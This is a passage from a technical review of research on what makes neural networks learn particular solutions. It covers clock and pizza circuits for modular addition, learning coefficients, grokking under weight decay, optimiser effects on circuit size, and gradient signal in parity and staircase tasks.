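This leaves out the distance of the average from the centre, which multiplies the result. The network in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons shared four frequencies, and the error for each frequency was between 3% and 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, all the measured errors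 were below 10%.

The scores of the closely studied network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 and 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

This term favours the correct answer when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza is weakest. For example, if its weight is 0.42 relative to the main term, the combined factor in front of cos(k(a + b − c)) stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, whereas the pizza's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The accompanying pizzas have a similar effect. A network can therefore follow the pizza's steps and still produce scores much like the clock's.

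In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of calculation as a majority vote. They trained two-layer networks without attention on all pairs modulo 23. Each of the 512 neurons again settled on one frequency, and its output angle was twice its input angle. A single neuron's vote is noisy because the useful signal is mixed with terms that depend on the neuron's own direction φ. These terms cancel when the neurons' directions are evenly spread.

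Their proof replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the pizza's extra factor cos²(k(a − b)/2). If all 11 frequencies contribute equally, the total score is highest at the correct answer, a + b, and has peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 10, the highest peak is at 13 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 20. The network outputs the correct answer because it has the highest score, and larger weights increase its lead over the other peaks.

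Squaring is a good substitute for ReLU. When He, Wang and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value in a trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing it with the identity or cubing reduced accuracy to about 4%, roughly the rate for guessing at random among 23 answers.

This weakens one of the distinctions between the clock and the pizza. Zhong and colleagues separated them partly because the clock needs multiplication and the pizza needs the absolute value. But squaring a sum also multiplies its parts, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². If a trained network works equally well with the square or the absolute value, then multiplication and the absolute value can play much the same role in it.

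### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one break a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, to add 8 and 6 modulo 12, one can add their remainders modulo 3, where 2 + 0 = 2, and modulo 4, where 0 + 2 = 2. The answer is 2, because it is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and by 4.

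Even when p is prime and can't be split into smaller factors, a neuron with frequency f activates for a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer. Groups at other frequencies narrow it further, until one answer stands out.

The evidence is that first-layer neurons in clock, pizza and attention-free networks all have inputs close to

cos(ka + φ₁) + cos(kb + φ₂)

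McCracken and colleagues could often replace the neurons with fitted waves of this kind without reducing accuracy. In transformers with several layers, neurons in later layers also needed terms that depend on a + b. For a modulus of 66, which isn't prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66, as the exact theorem suggests.

The two algorithms can still differ in their details under this argument. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a standard search program that store their data differently, and say that very different clock and pizza circuits can compute the same features. At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, so volume can't predict which algorithm a network learns, but it could still predict which version.

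Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They took two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one labelled clock and the other pizza, and examined the inputs to first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc that averaging produces, whereas a clock should produce a circle with an empty middle. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern previously associated with the pizza.

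They also prove that if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the points form a disc when the two waves always have matching phases, and a torus (the surface of a ring) when the phases are independent. But the clock's cos(k(a + b)) is not such a sum, so the theorem excludes the clock by assumption. The case against the clock therefore depends on whether neurons in trained networks satisfy that assumption. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report similar representations across hundreds of circuits.

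These results weaken the claim that the networks use two separate mechanisms, but the differences Zhong and colleagues measured remain. The standard network's scores barely depended on a − b, and its gradients were far from symmetric. The first difference might come from extra frequencies that compensate for the pizza's weakness, as in Yip and colleagues' networks, and the second from attention weights that depend on the input. The disc alone doesn't establish either explanation.

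### What a volume prediction would need

Testing whether volume predicts the learned algorithm on this task requires three things. The first is a rule that puts every accurate network in exactly one class. The rule could use Zhong and colleagues' two measures, but it would also need classes for networks with mixed or non-circular solutions. Leaving those networks out would discard about two-thirds of the one-layer runs.

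Next, we need the volume of each class at each value of α. Changing α changes what a given setting of the weights computes, but the distribution of starting weights can stay the same. If volume determines the outcome, the clock's share of the volume should overtake the pizza's at about the same α at which training switches, and that α should increase as the network gets wider. Intermediate values of α are the most informative. At α = 0, attention can't multiply the inputs, so finding few clocks there is little evidence about volume.

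Guess-and-check can't measure these volumes at p = 59. The training set has about 2,785 pairs, and random guessing would label them all correctly about once in 10⁴⁹³⁰ attempts. Even at p = 5, guessing all 25 answers would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Researchers would therefore have to adapt the Wang-Landau method or estimate the volume around individual trained networks. The second approach would also have to account for the number of equivalent copies of each solution.

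The volume hypothesis applies to solutions with equal loss, but a clock and a pizza that give the same answers can have different losses. Suppose each uses three circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, that contribute equally. When the two inputs differ by ten, the correct answer scores 3 in the clock but only 1.09 in the pizza, because the pizza's extra factor is small on two of the circles. To reach the same loss, the pizza's scores would have to be scaled up or more frequencies added, and either change could affect its volume. Requiring only correct labels would avoid this problem, but the solutions being compared might then have different losses.

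The last requirement, how often each outcome occurs across seeds, would be the easiest to obtain. A hundred runs at one setting would estimate a share near 50% with a standard error of about five percentage points. Yip and colleagues' runs took 11 to 12 minutes each on one graphics processor, so a hundred runs at each of 11 values of α would take about 210 hours of computing.

Counting which circle frequencies the networks learn would not be a useful test. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo p turns one frequency into another without changing the task. All frequencies therefore have equal volume, and training from randomly drawn weights should produce each equally often on average. Yip and colleagues found a roughly even spread across their networks, but the symmetry would produce this whether or not volume matters. He, Wang and colleagues' analysis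 indicates that, within a single run, each neuron's frequency depends on its starting weights.

### Learning coefficients for modular addition

No published work appears to have compared the volumes of the clock and the pizza. The closest measurements are of the learning coefficient, which Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated for one-layer networks in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, using Lau and colleagues' sampling method. They report it as an effective dimension, which is twice the λ used earlier.

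For networks that had learned modular addition, the estimate grew almost linearly with p, at about 8p. They give a theoretical minimum of 4p for a network with one circuit, and suggest that the estimate is twice as large because an accurate solution in these networks needs at least two circuits. The number of circuits otherwise made little difference. At p = 53, networks had four to seven circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of one another. Making the networks larger increased the estimate only slightly.

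For comparison, they trained networks to memorise a table of random answers, where the only rule was that swapping a and b left the answer unchanged. For tables up to p = 25, the estimate grew with the number of memorised entries, as 0.8p² plus a constant. Going from p = 10 to p = 20 therefore adds about 240 to the estimate for the random table, compared with about 80 for addition, where the estimate grows as 8p. The fit was worse for larger tables, which the networks had trouble memorising.

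These measurements show that the estimator can distinguish a compact rule from a lookup table in networks of a realistic size for this task. But the two kinds of network learned different functions, so the result doesn't show that volume can distinguish two mechanisms for the same function. Panickssery and Vaintrob planned a further post on distinguishing clock circuits from pizza circuits, but did not report separate estimates for the two.

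The learning coefficient might be the same for the clock and the pizza. The 4p minimum plausibly arises because each of the p numbers needs two coordinates on an input circle and two on an output circle. Both algorithms use such circles, so this part of the coefficient would not differ. Any difference in volume would have to come from the attention and ReLU layers, or from the constant factors and numbers of equivalent copies that the coefficient leaves out.

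## Weight decay and circuit efficiency as rival explanations

The main rival to the volume hypothesis also comes from work on modular addition. Networks trained on this task often fit the whole training set early while doing no better than chance on new pairs, then abruptly reach nearly 100% accuracy on new pairs thousands of steps later. Power and colleagues reported this delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking. The training loss is already low during the delay, so a better fit to the data doesn't obviously explain why the network replaces a memorised solution with one that generalises. Volume could explain it if solutions that generalise take up more of the parameter space, while the rival explanation is that they need smaller weights.

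### Why memorising costs more as the dataset grows

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent this has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

penalised loss = loss + (μ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where μ sets the strength of the decay. The sum of squared weights is the squared norm.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between two circuits in the same network. A memorising circuit stores the answer to each training example, while a generalising circuit calculates it. Either can score the correct answers far enough above the others to achieve a low loss. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger scores for the same parameter norm.

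On this account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. It is slower because its parts help only in combination. In the clock algorithm, for example, placing the numbers on a circle is useless until later layers add the angles. The memorising circuit therefore forms first and fits the training set. Weight decay then continually lowers the scores, while the gradient raises them again. Because the generalising circuit produces a larger score for the same parameter norm, it gradually replaces the memorising circuit.

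Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. Each memorised example needs some weight of its own, but a circuit that calculates sums works equally well for any number of examples. In the invented figures below, memorising requires 0.5 units of squared norm per example, and generalising requires 600 units in total.

| Training examples | Squared norm to memorise | Squared norm to generalise | Cheaper circuit |
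|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 600 | memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | equal |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | generalising |

Varma and colleagues call the crossing point, here 1,200 examples, the critical dataset size. The strength μ multiplies both penalties, so changing it doesn't move the crossing point.

Varma and colleagues confirmed four predictions on small transformers. First, memorising circuits, which they isolated by training on random labels, became less efficient as the dataset grew, while generalising circuits did not. Second, if a network that has already generalised continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, weight decay should favour memorising again, even though no example contradicts the rule. Test accuracy did collapse, with a sharp transition as the subset got smaller, an effect they call ungrokking. Third, the accuracy that remained didn't depend on the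 strength of the weight decay. Fourth, they produced cases of semi-grokking, in which a network trained on a dataset near the critical size improves late but stops at an intermediate accuracy.

The invented example suggests why intermediate outcomes occur near the crossing point. In a two-layer ReLU network without threshold terms, doubling every weight quadruples the scores, so the squared norm a circuit needs is proportional to the score it produces. With 1,200 examples, any division of the score between the two circuits requires a squared norm of 600, so weight decay favours no particular split. With 3,000 examples, moving any of the score to the generalising circuit reduces the norm. The argument is weaker for deeper networks. With three layers, scores grow as the cube of the norm, and an even split requires about 26% more squared norm than using either circuit alone.

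Experiments with wrong labels also fit the account. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones. The table shows how the outcome changed with weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
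| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | fitted | fitted | almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | generalises well |
| 0.001 | training fails to converge | | |

At a weight decay of 0.0001, the network must both calculate most answers and memorise the exceptions. Memorising each exception increases the weight norm, and at 0.0005 the penalty for that increase outweighs the reduction in loss.

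However, in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, weight decay also matters earlier in training. Each neuron has weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. When all weights are small, each set's component at a given frequency grows in proportion to the product of the other two sets' components, and weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If all three components have size s, their growth rate is Cs² − μs for some constant C, so they grow only if s starts above μ/C. Weight decay therefore helps determine which neurons survive from the start, and their survival depends on their random initial weights as well as on how efficient the finished circuit would be.

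A competition between circuits also implies that the generalising one exists before accuracy rises. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for this circuit in networks with 256 ReLU neurons trained on addition modulo 97. With 30% of the training labels corrupted, the final networks scored 0.40% on new pairs. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves that matched their main frequency and phases, and the rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The same procedure recovered substantial accuracy from networks saved just after they had fitted the training set. A control with random weights indicated that the procedure doesn't create the accuracy by itself.

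The rebuilding contributes some of the solution, because it imposes a clean wave shape and gives every neuron the same strength. But the frequencies and phases come from the trained network, so a network can contain most of a working addition circuit while its outputs look like pure memorisation.

### When low norm and large volume disagree

Circuit efficiency and volume overlap because the usual definition of volume already rewards a low norm. If the initialisation distribution is normal with spread σ for every weight, the density at a particular setting of the weights is proportional to exp(−squared norm / 2σ²). For a region small enough that the density hardly changes across it,

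log volume ≈ −(squared norm)/(2σ²) + log(ordinary size of the region) + constant

Weight decay corresponds to the first term. It pulls the weights towards the setting with the highest density, whereas volume also depends on how many nearby settings work equally well. The two accounts agree if low-norm solutions also lie in wide regions, or if differences in norm outweigh differences in width.

Weight decay and Gaussian-weighted volume can favour different solutions when the lower-norm solution lies in a narrower region. Suppose solution a has a squared norm of 600 and solution b has 700. With σ = 1, the Gaussian density at a is e⁵⁰ times higher. If b's region is three times as wide in each of 100 directions, its unweighted volume is 3¹⁰⁰ times larger, or about e¹¹⁰. Solution b then has about e⁶⁰ times the weighted volume, although weight decay favours a. With σ = 0.5, the density ratio rises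 to e²⁰⁰, so a has both the lower norm and the larger weighted volume.

In the earlier network with two ReLU neurons, weight decay favours neither one active neuron nor two, because the smallest squared norm that produces a slope of 1 is 2 in both cases. But with small starting weights, volume favours two active neurons, while gradient flow without weight decay favours one.

A critical dataset size can't distinguish the two accounts, because both can explain one. In the volume account, the free energy formula allows the solution with the most posterior probability to change as data are added. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates of the learning coefficient λ also grew with the number of random answers a network had memorised, as the norm does in Varma and colleagues' account.

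Varying the strength of weight decay is a better test. In the volume formula, changing σ rescales the norm term but not the size term, which generally moves the point at which two solutions have equal volume. The circuit-efficiency account predicts that the crossing point does not move. Varma and colleagues' finding that ungrokking led to the same accuracy at different strengths therefore favours norm over volume. The finding isn't decisive, because the crossing point would also hardly move under the volume formula if differences in norm were much larger than differences in size throughout the range they tested.

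### Do generalising solutions have lower learning coefficients?

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* argues directly for volume, describing grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a high λ to a generalising basin with a lower one. Its theory covers two-layer networks trained on modular addition with squared error. These networks have 2p inputs, K hidden neurons that each square their input, and p outputs.

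For a generalising solution that uses all its neurons, the paper gives

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so there are 3p − 1 independent ways to change the output, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. For a memorising solution, the paper assumes that the first layer is frozen at its random starting values and only the outgoing weights can vary. Under this assumption, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

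In the main experiment, these formulas alone give the memorising solution the lower coefficient. With p at 53 and K at 1,024, the coefficient is 80,896 for generalising and at most 27,136 for memorising. This comparison and the other checks of the formulas below were calculated for this report. The order reverses only if the generalising solution uses about a third of the neurons or fewer. The paper allows for solutions that use fewer neurons, but it also reports that the measured coefficient of trained networks rose in proportion to width, and takes this as a sign that wide networks are not just small ones with redundant neurons added.

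The comparison is also uneven because freezing the first layer removes directions in which a memorising network could change. Lžičař's comparison of a lookup table with a shared rule had the same problem.

The generalising formula also counts too many directions at this width. It implies 161,792 independent ways to change the outputs, but a complete addition table modulo 53 has only 53³ = 148,877 outputs. The formula overcounts because it assumes that every change in the quadratic functions the network computes affects the loss. Some of those changes never affect any output, because each input contains exactly one first number and one second number. The formula may still hold for narrower networks.

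The claim that training moves to a lower λ is therefore based on measurements. The researchers trained networks from 100 seeds and estimated λ throughout, using only the training data. λ rose to a peak during the delay, then fell as accuracy on new pairs improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The average curvature of the loss changed similarly at first. But after the networks had generalised, λ kept falling while the curvature rose, so the two don't measure the same thing.

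Changing the sampler's settings altered the estimates by orders of magnitude on the same trained network, so the researchers kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. The networks also trained with weight decay, which the researchers suggest contributed to the late fall in λ. The weight norm could fall and the volume could grow during the same transition, and these runs can't show which change drives it.

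The paper doesn't claim to explain when grokking happens. Free energy describes how the preferred solution changes as data are added, but grokking happens on a fixed dataset. The paper attributes the timing to the optimiser. In its experiments, larger learning rates shortened the delay and lowered the peak in λ. The paper describes this connection as interpretive, not derived.

### Generalising without a low norm

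*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* accepts that volume favours generalisation. It compares a network that has memorised its training set to a disordered glass, and explains the delay before generalisation as the glass slowly rearranging into a more stable state.

The paper's volume-guided optimiser found generalising solutions without a delay, and these have a high norm, so a low norm is not necessary for generalisation. One would expect a volume-guided search to find high norms if nothing limits the size of the weights, because with a million weights, enlarging the radius of a ball by 0.1% multiplies its volume by about e¹⁰⁰⁰. But the result doesn't show that norm is unimportant in ordinary training, which follows gradients and usually includes weight decay.

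The sampled networks also showed no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising. Networks with low training loss and intermediate test accuracy were not much rarer than those with lower or higher test accuracy, which is some evidence against two separate basins. However, the counts group together all networks with the same loss and accuracy, so they can't rule out obstacles on the paths that training takes.

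Grokking can also occur with no weight decay at all. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove this for a model simple enough to analyse completely. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, a weak but perfectly reliable core feature εy, and d random nuisance features that have nothing to do with the label. The model outputs

u · v · (core feature) + (weighted sum of nuisance features)

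and learns u, v and the nuisance weights by gradient flow on the squared error. The nuisance weights quickly fit most of the training labels by exploiting chance correlations. The core feature takes a time proportional to 1/ε, because its gradient is proportional to ε.

One of their experiments used 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01. The nuisance features alone can label about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but they are useless on new data. They still leave about a tenth of the squared error, which slowly trains the core feature. Without weight decay, the model eventually passed 95% test accuracy.

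The solution that generalises has a much larger norm in this example. Using the core feature fully requires uv = 100, so u and v are both 10 and the squared norm is 200. The best fit from nuisance features alone has a squared norm of about 9. (These norms and the 99.9% were calculated from the model for this report.) The generalising solution wins because its training loss is lower. The example is therefore limited evidence about volume, since the volume hypothesis compares solutions with equal loss.

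Weight decay works against generalisation in this model. The contribution of the core feature, which should be 1, settles at about

1 − μ / (ε(1 − d/n))

where n is the number of examples, or at 0 if the formula gives a negative number. With μ = 0.0001 this is 0.9, and the model still generalises. With μ = 0.001 it is 0, and the model never does.

The penalty on u and v also acts as a different norm on the core feature. The smallest penalty for a contribution θ = εuv is μ|θ|/ε, which is proportional to the contribution's absolute size instead of its square and increases as the signal gets weaker. The weight decay penalty on a solution therefore depends on how the network builds that solution from its weights.

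A critical dataset size can come from the gradient alone, without a comparison of norms. If the nuisance features outnumber the examples, the network can use them to fit every label exactly. No gradient is then left to train the core feature, and test accuracy stays at chance.

The effect of weight decay also varies between tasks. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced grokking by enlarging the starting weights and ordinary learning by shrinking them, with the same data and weight decay. One task was to classify grids of up and down spins from a model of magnetism as ordered or disordered. During the delay on this task, the updates pointed almost straight towards zero, as they would if weight decay accounted for nearly all of each update, and the network's features did not improve. On modular addition, the updates pointed much less towards zero, and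 the wave patterns in the weights sharpened throughout the delay. An explanation based simply on shedding excess norm therefore fits the spin task better than modular addition, the task that inspired most theories of grokking.

### One algorithm, circuits of different sizes

The networks that grokked and those that learned steadily still ended up with the same kind of features. On addition modulo 113, Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how far each neuron's weights concentrated on a single frequency. A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally scores 0.5 on this measure. The average was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning.

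They then deleted the smallest weights and recorded how fast accuracy fell. Some steadily trained networks stayed accurate after far more deletion than any network that had grokked. With stronger weight decay and small starting weights, 5% of the weights were enough for 95% accuracy. But the concentration on single frequencies had almost disappeared in those networks, so the claim that features stay the same doesn't apply to them. The advantage of steady training seen in the main experiments also disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200.

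The estimated learning coefficient, λ, showed no relationship with how much of a network the researchers could delete, so a low λ is not a reliable sign of a small circuit. This surprised the researchers, because both quantities seem to measure redundancy. One possible reason for the lack of a relationship is that λ describes tiny changes to all the weights, whereas deletion makes large changes to some of them.

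Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed the circuit more precisely by altering only the learning rule. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, and compared runs with the same data and starting weights. To measure the size of a circuit, they took the norm a of each first-layer neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

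effective number of neurons = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

This is 256 if all the norms are equal. If three neurons have equal norms and the rest have zero, it is 3.

Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser gave an effective number of about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. In the altered version, the researchers rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same size for every neuron, without changing its direction. The effective number rose to about 254, and mean test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976.

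The explanation is that these runs added weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescaled the total. Adam takes steps of roughly the same length whatever the size of its input, so a neuron with a tiny gradient takes a full-sized step that is mostly decay, and its weights shrink. Two controls support this. Rescaling only the decay term for each neuron spread the circuit just as widely. Equalising the gradients while preserving each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay left the circuit concentrated, at 57% of the layer.

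Other optimisers followed the same pattern. Seven of them, all with the same form of weight decay, used an effective 47% to 61% of the layer. Nero, which normalises the gradient separately for each neuron and uses no weight decay, used 99%.

Circuit efficiency can't explain this difference. The training loss, the margin of the correct answers over the others and the parameter norm all stayed within a few percent of their original values, so the concentrated and distributed circuits are about equally efficient. Volume alone can't explain it either. The loss function and the starting distribution were the same in both cases, so each circuit had the same volume under either learning rule, but the rules consistently produced different circuits. When Sager and colleagues switched an already trained network to equalised gradients, its effective size rose from 60% of the layer to over 95% within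 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. This suggests that the original learning rule, rather than a barrier, had kept the circuit concentrated.

All the learning rules that grokked still produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, which represents the numbers as angles and adds them. This is consistent with volume determining the algorithm and the optimiser determining the circuit, but it is equally consistent with the gradient making only one algorithm easy to find, since the researchers didn't measure the volume of any alternative. They distinguished this algorithm from the pizza algorithm partly by fitting a formula to the networks' output scores. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Yip and colleagues found a network that follows the pizza algorithm's steps but produces scores much like the clock algorithm's.

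Some learning rules never reached the algorithm. Sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, and feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random numbers, both fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The weights remaining in directions that don't affect the training outputs had a norm of 26 to 135 in the runs that memorised, compared with 5.3 to 8.5 in the runs that grokked. This supports the idea that weight decay must remove such weight before a network generalises. But weight decay can do so only if the learning signal doesn't keep putting the weight back, which depends on the learning rule.

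The size of the circuit also affected later learning. When the researchers retrained the addition networks on subtraction, the concentrated ones took 640 epochs to reach 90% test accuracy and the distributed ones took 1,540. A new network took 1,410. Much of the concentrated networks' advantage came from their nearly unused neurons. Removing these neurons did not change accuracy on addition, but it increased the retraining time to about 1,200 epochs.

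## Which solutions gradients can find: parities and staircase functions

Explanations based on volume and weight decay compare finished solutions. Another explanation is that a network learns the solution the gradient points towards early in training, regardless of that solution's volume. If the early gradient barely points towards a solution, training may not find it in a reasonable time, even if it has a low norm and a large volume. Researchers have developed this explanation mostly by studying parity, a task where gradients are unusually uninformative.

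### Why a parity gives the gradient so little signal

In the k-sparse parity task, each input is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. (Here n counts input bits, not training examples.) The learner has to find which k bits determine the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits.

Twenty examples are enough to identify the right candidate about 98% of the time, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the bits quickly even when n is large.

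Gradient descent instead averages over the examples. On random inputs, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, start from the fact that any two different parities are uncorrelated. A guess that correctly identifies two of the three bits therefore agrees with the label half the time, just as often as a guess that identifies none.

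The statistical-query argument turns this into a lower bound. It applies to learners that never see individual examples and can only obtain the average of some quantity over the data, to within an error of τ. Suppose the learner queries the average of q(x) · label, where q is any function with values between −1 and 1. Because parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of q's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more. With τ = 0.1, that is at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates. For all the others, 0 is within τ of the true average, so an answer of 0 rules out at most 100 candidates, and the learner needs about 196 queries. In general, the number of queries grows as n^k · τ².

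A gradient contains one such average for every weight, so the bound is no obstacle to a large network at n = 50 and k = 3, but it matters at larger k. The bound also assumes that the averages are imprecise. Barak and colleagues note that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently with accurate enough gradients and a very particular architecture, but ordinary training has neither.

We can calculate the signal in an ordinary gradient for one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, trained to make its output agree with the label. The gradient for bit i's weight depends on the average of label × xᵢ over the inputs that activate the neuron, which are those with more +1s than −1s. With k = 2, the label is the product of the two relevant bits, so if bit i is relevant, label × xᵢ is the other relevant bit, which is +1 more often than not on these inputs. If bit i is irrelevant, label × xᵢ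 is a product of three different bits, which is +1 and −1 almost equally often.

| n = 51 | Gradient size for a relevant bit | Gradient size for an irrelevant bit | Examples needed before noise falls to the size of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 160 |
| k = 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 380,000 |

Barak and colleagues call the difference in gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits a Fourier gap. With enough examples, the first gradient already shows which bits are relevant. But the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1).

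### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Barak and colleagues then tested how well ordinary training works. They used n of 10, 20 or 30 and k of 2, 3 or 4, with fifteen network designs, three loss functions, three kinds of starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. The designs included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions. In every combination, SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs for at least one of four learning rates. Transformers, and two-layer networks with the minimum of k neurons, were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

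The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, which is close to the best the statistical-query bound allows. But the exponent increased at larger n, so the pattern on small tasks doesn't continue indefinitely.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. One explanation would be that SGD wanders at random until it happens on the right bits, much as Langevin dynamics would. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject it:

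- A random search is most likely to succeed on its very first try, and less likely on each later one. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start.
- Runs with the same starting weights but different batches took similar times, whereas different starting weights gave very different times.
- If wider networks were searching many places at once, they would keep getting faster. Beyond a certain width they didn't.

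These results count against the idea that training finds solutions by mixing over the parameter space. They don't rule out the weaker versions of the volume hypothesis, which require only that the outcomes of training match those predicted by volume.

A simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed exactly is the easiest place to see what happens during the plateau. It divides the input bits into k groups, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. With the loss they chose, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If k = 3 and every weight starts at 1, all three relevant weights have the same value v, which grows at a rate of v². At time t, v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The table shows the accuracy with 100 bits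 in each group.

| Time t | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. The other 99 bits in each group together still outweigh the relevant one, and the network is right only when exactly one or all three of the sums have the right sign. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k ≥ 3, the share of training time spent at an error above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

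In ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any weight since initialisation. This measure rose during the plateau, and it distinguished networks learning a parity from networks trained on random labels. Their proof that ordinary two-layer networks learn parities is narrower than the experiments. It covers only even k, and it assumes weights that start at +1 or −1 and batches of around n^k examples.

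### Staircase functions and leap complexity

Some functions contain a hard parity and are still easy to learn, because they also contain simpler terms that lead to it. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, defined a class of such functions. The standard example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where the x's are three unknown bits among n. The target is now a number instead of a label. The term x₁ correlates with the target, so the gradient reveals x₁ almost immediately. On inputs where x₁ = 1, the term x₁x₂ is just x₂, so a neuron that responds mainly to those inputs gets a strong signal for x₂. The same then happens for x₃. The function x₁x₂x₃ depends on the same three bits but has no such steps, and training must find all three together.

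Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference by the leap. Suppose a function is written as a sum of products of bits, with the terms in some order. The leap is the largest number of bits in any one term that appear in no earlier term, using the order that makes this number smallest. They conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at every step needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1.

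| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples needed with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | n⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | n⁶ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. For n = 100, they give 100 steps for the first target, 10,000 for the next two and 10¹⁰ for the last. Adding one intermediate term to the six-bit parity therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million. Methods with fixed features, such as the infinitely wide networks behind the Gaussian-process estimate, don't benefit in this way because the number of examples they need depends only on the longest term.

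Only parts of this table have been proved. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proved that two-layer networks can learn the three-bit staircase from a number of examples proportional to n, and that they can't learn x₁x₂x₃ from that few. The proof applies to very wide networks in which each neuron contributes a tiny share of the output. It also covers other functions with a leap of 1, except for some whose coefficients have special values, such as certain symmetric functions.

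The n² rate for x₁x₂x₃ is still a conjecture when the inputs are bits. The 2023 paper proves the corresponding rate for normally distributed inputs and a modified SGD that trains the first layer before the second and stops the weights from growing too large. All of these results also assume that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows.

The paper's simulations used ordinary SGD. One target function took 100 input bits and had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, with each term containing all the bits of the previous one. A network with 300 neurons learned the terms in that order. Its loss stayed flat before each new term and then dropped. The longest plateau came before the last term, which adds five bits at once.

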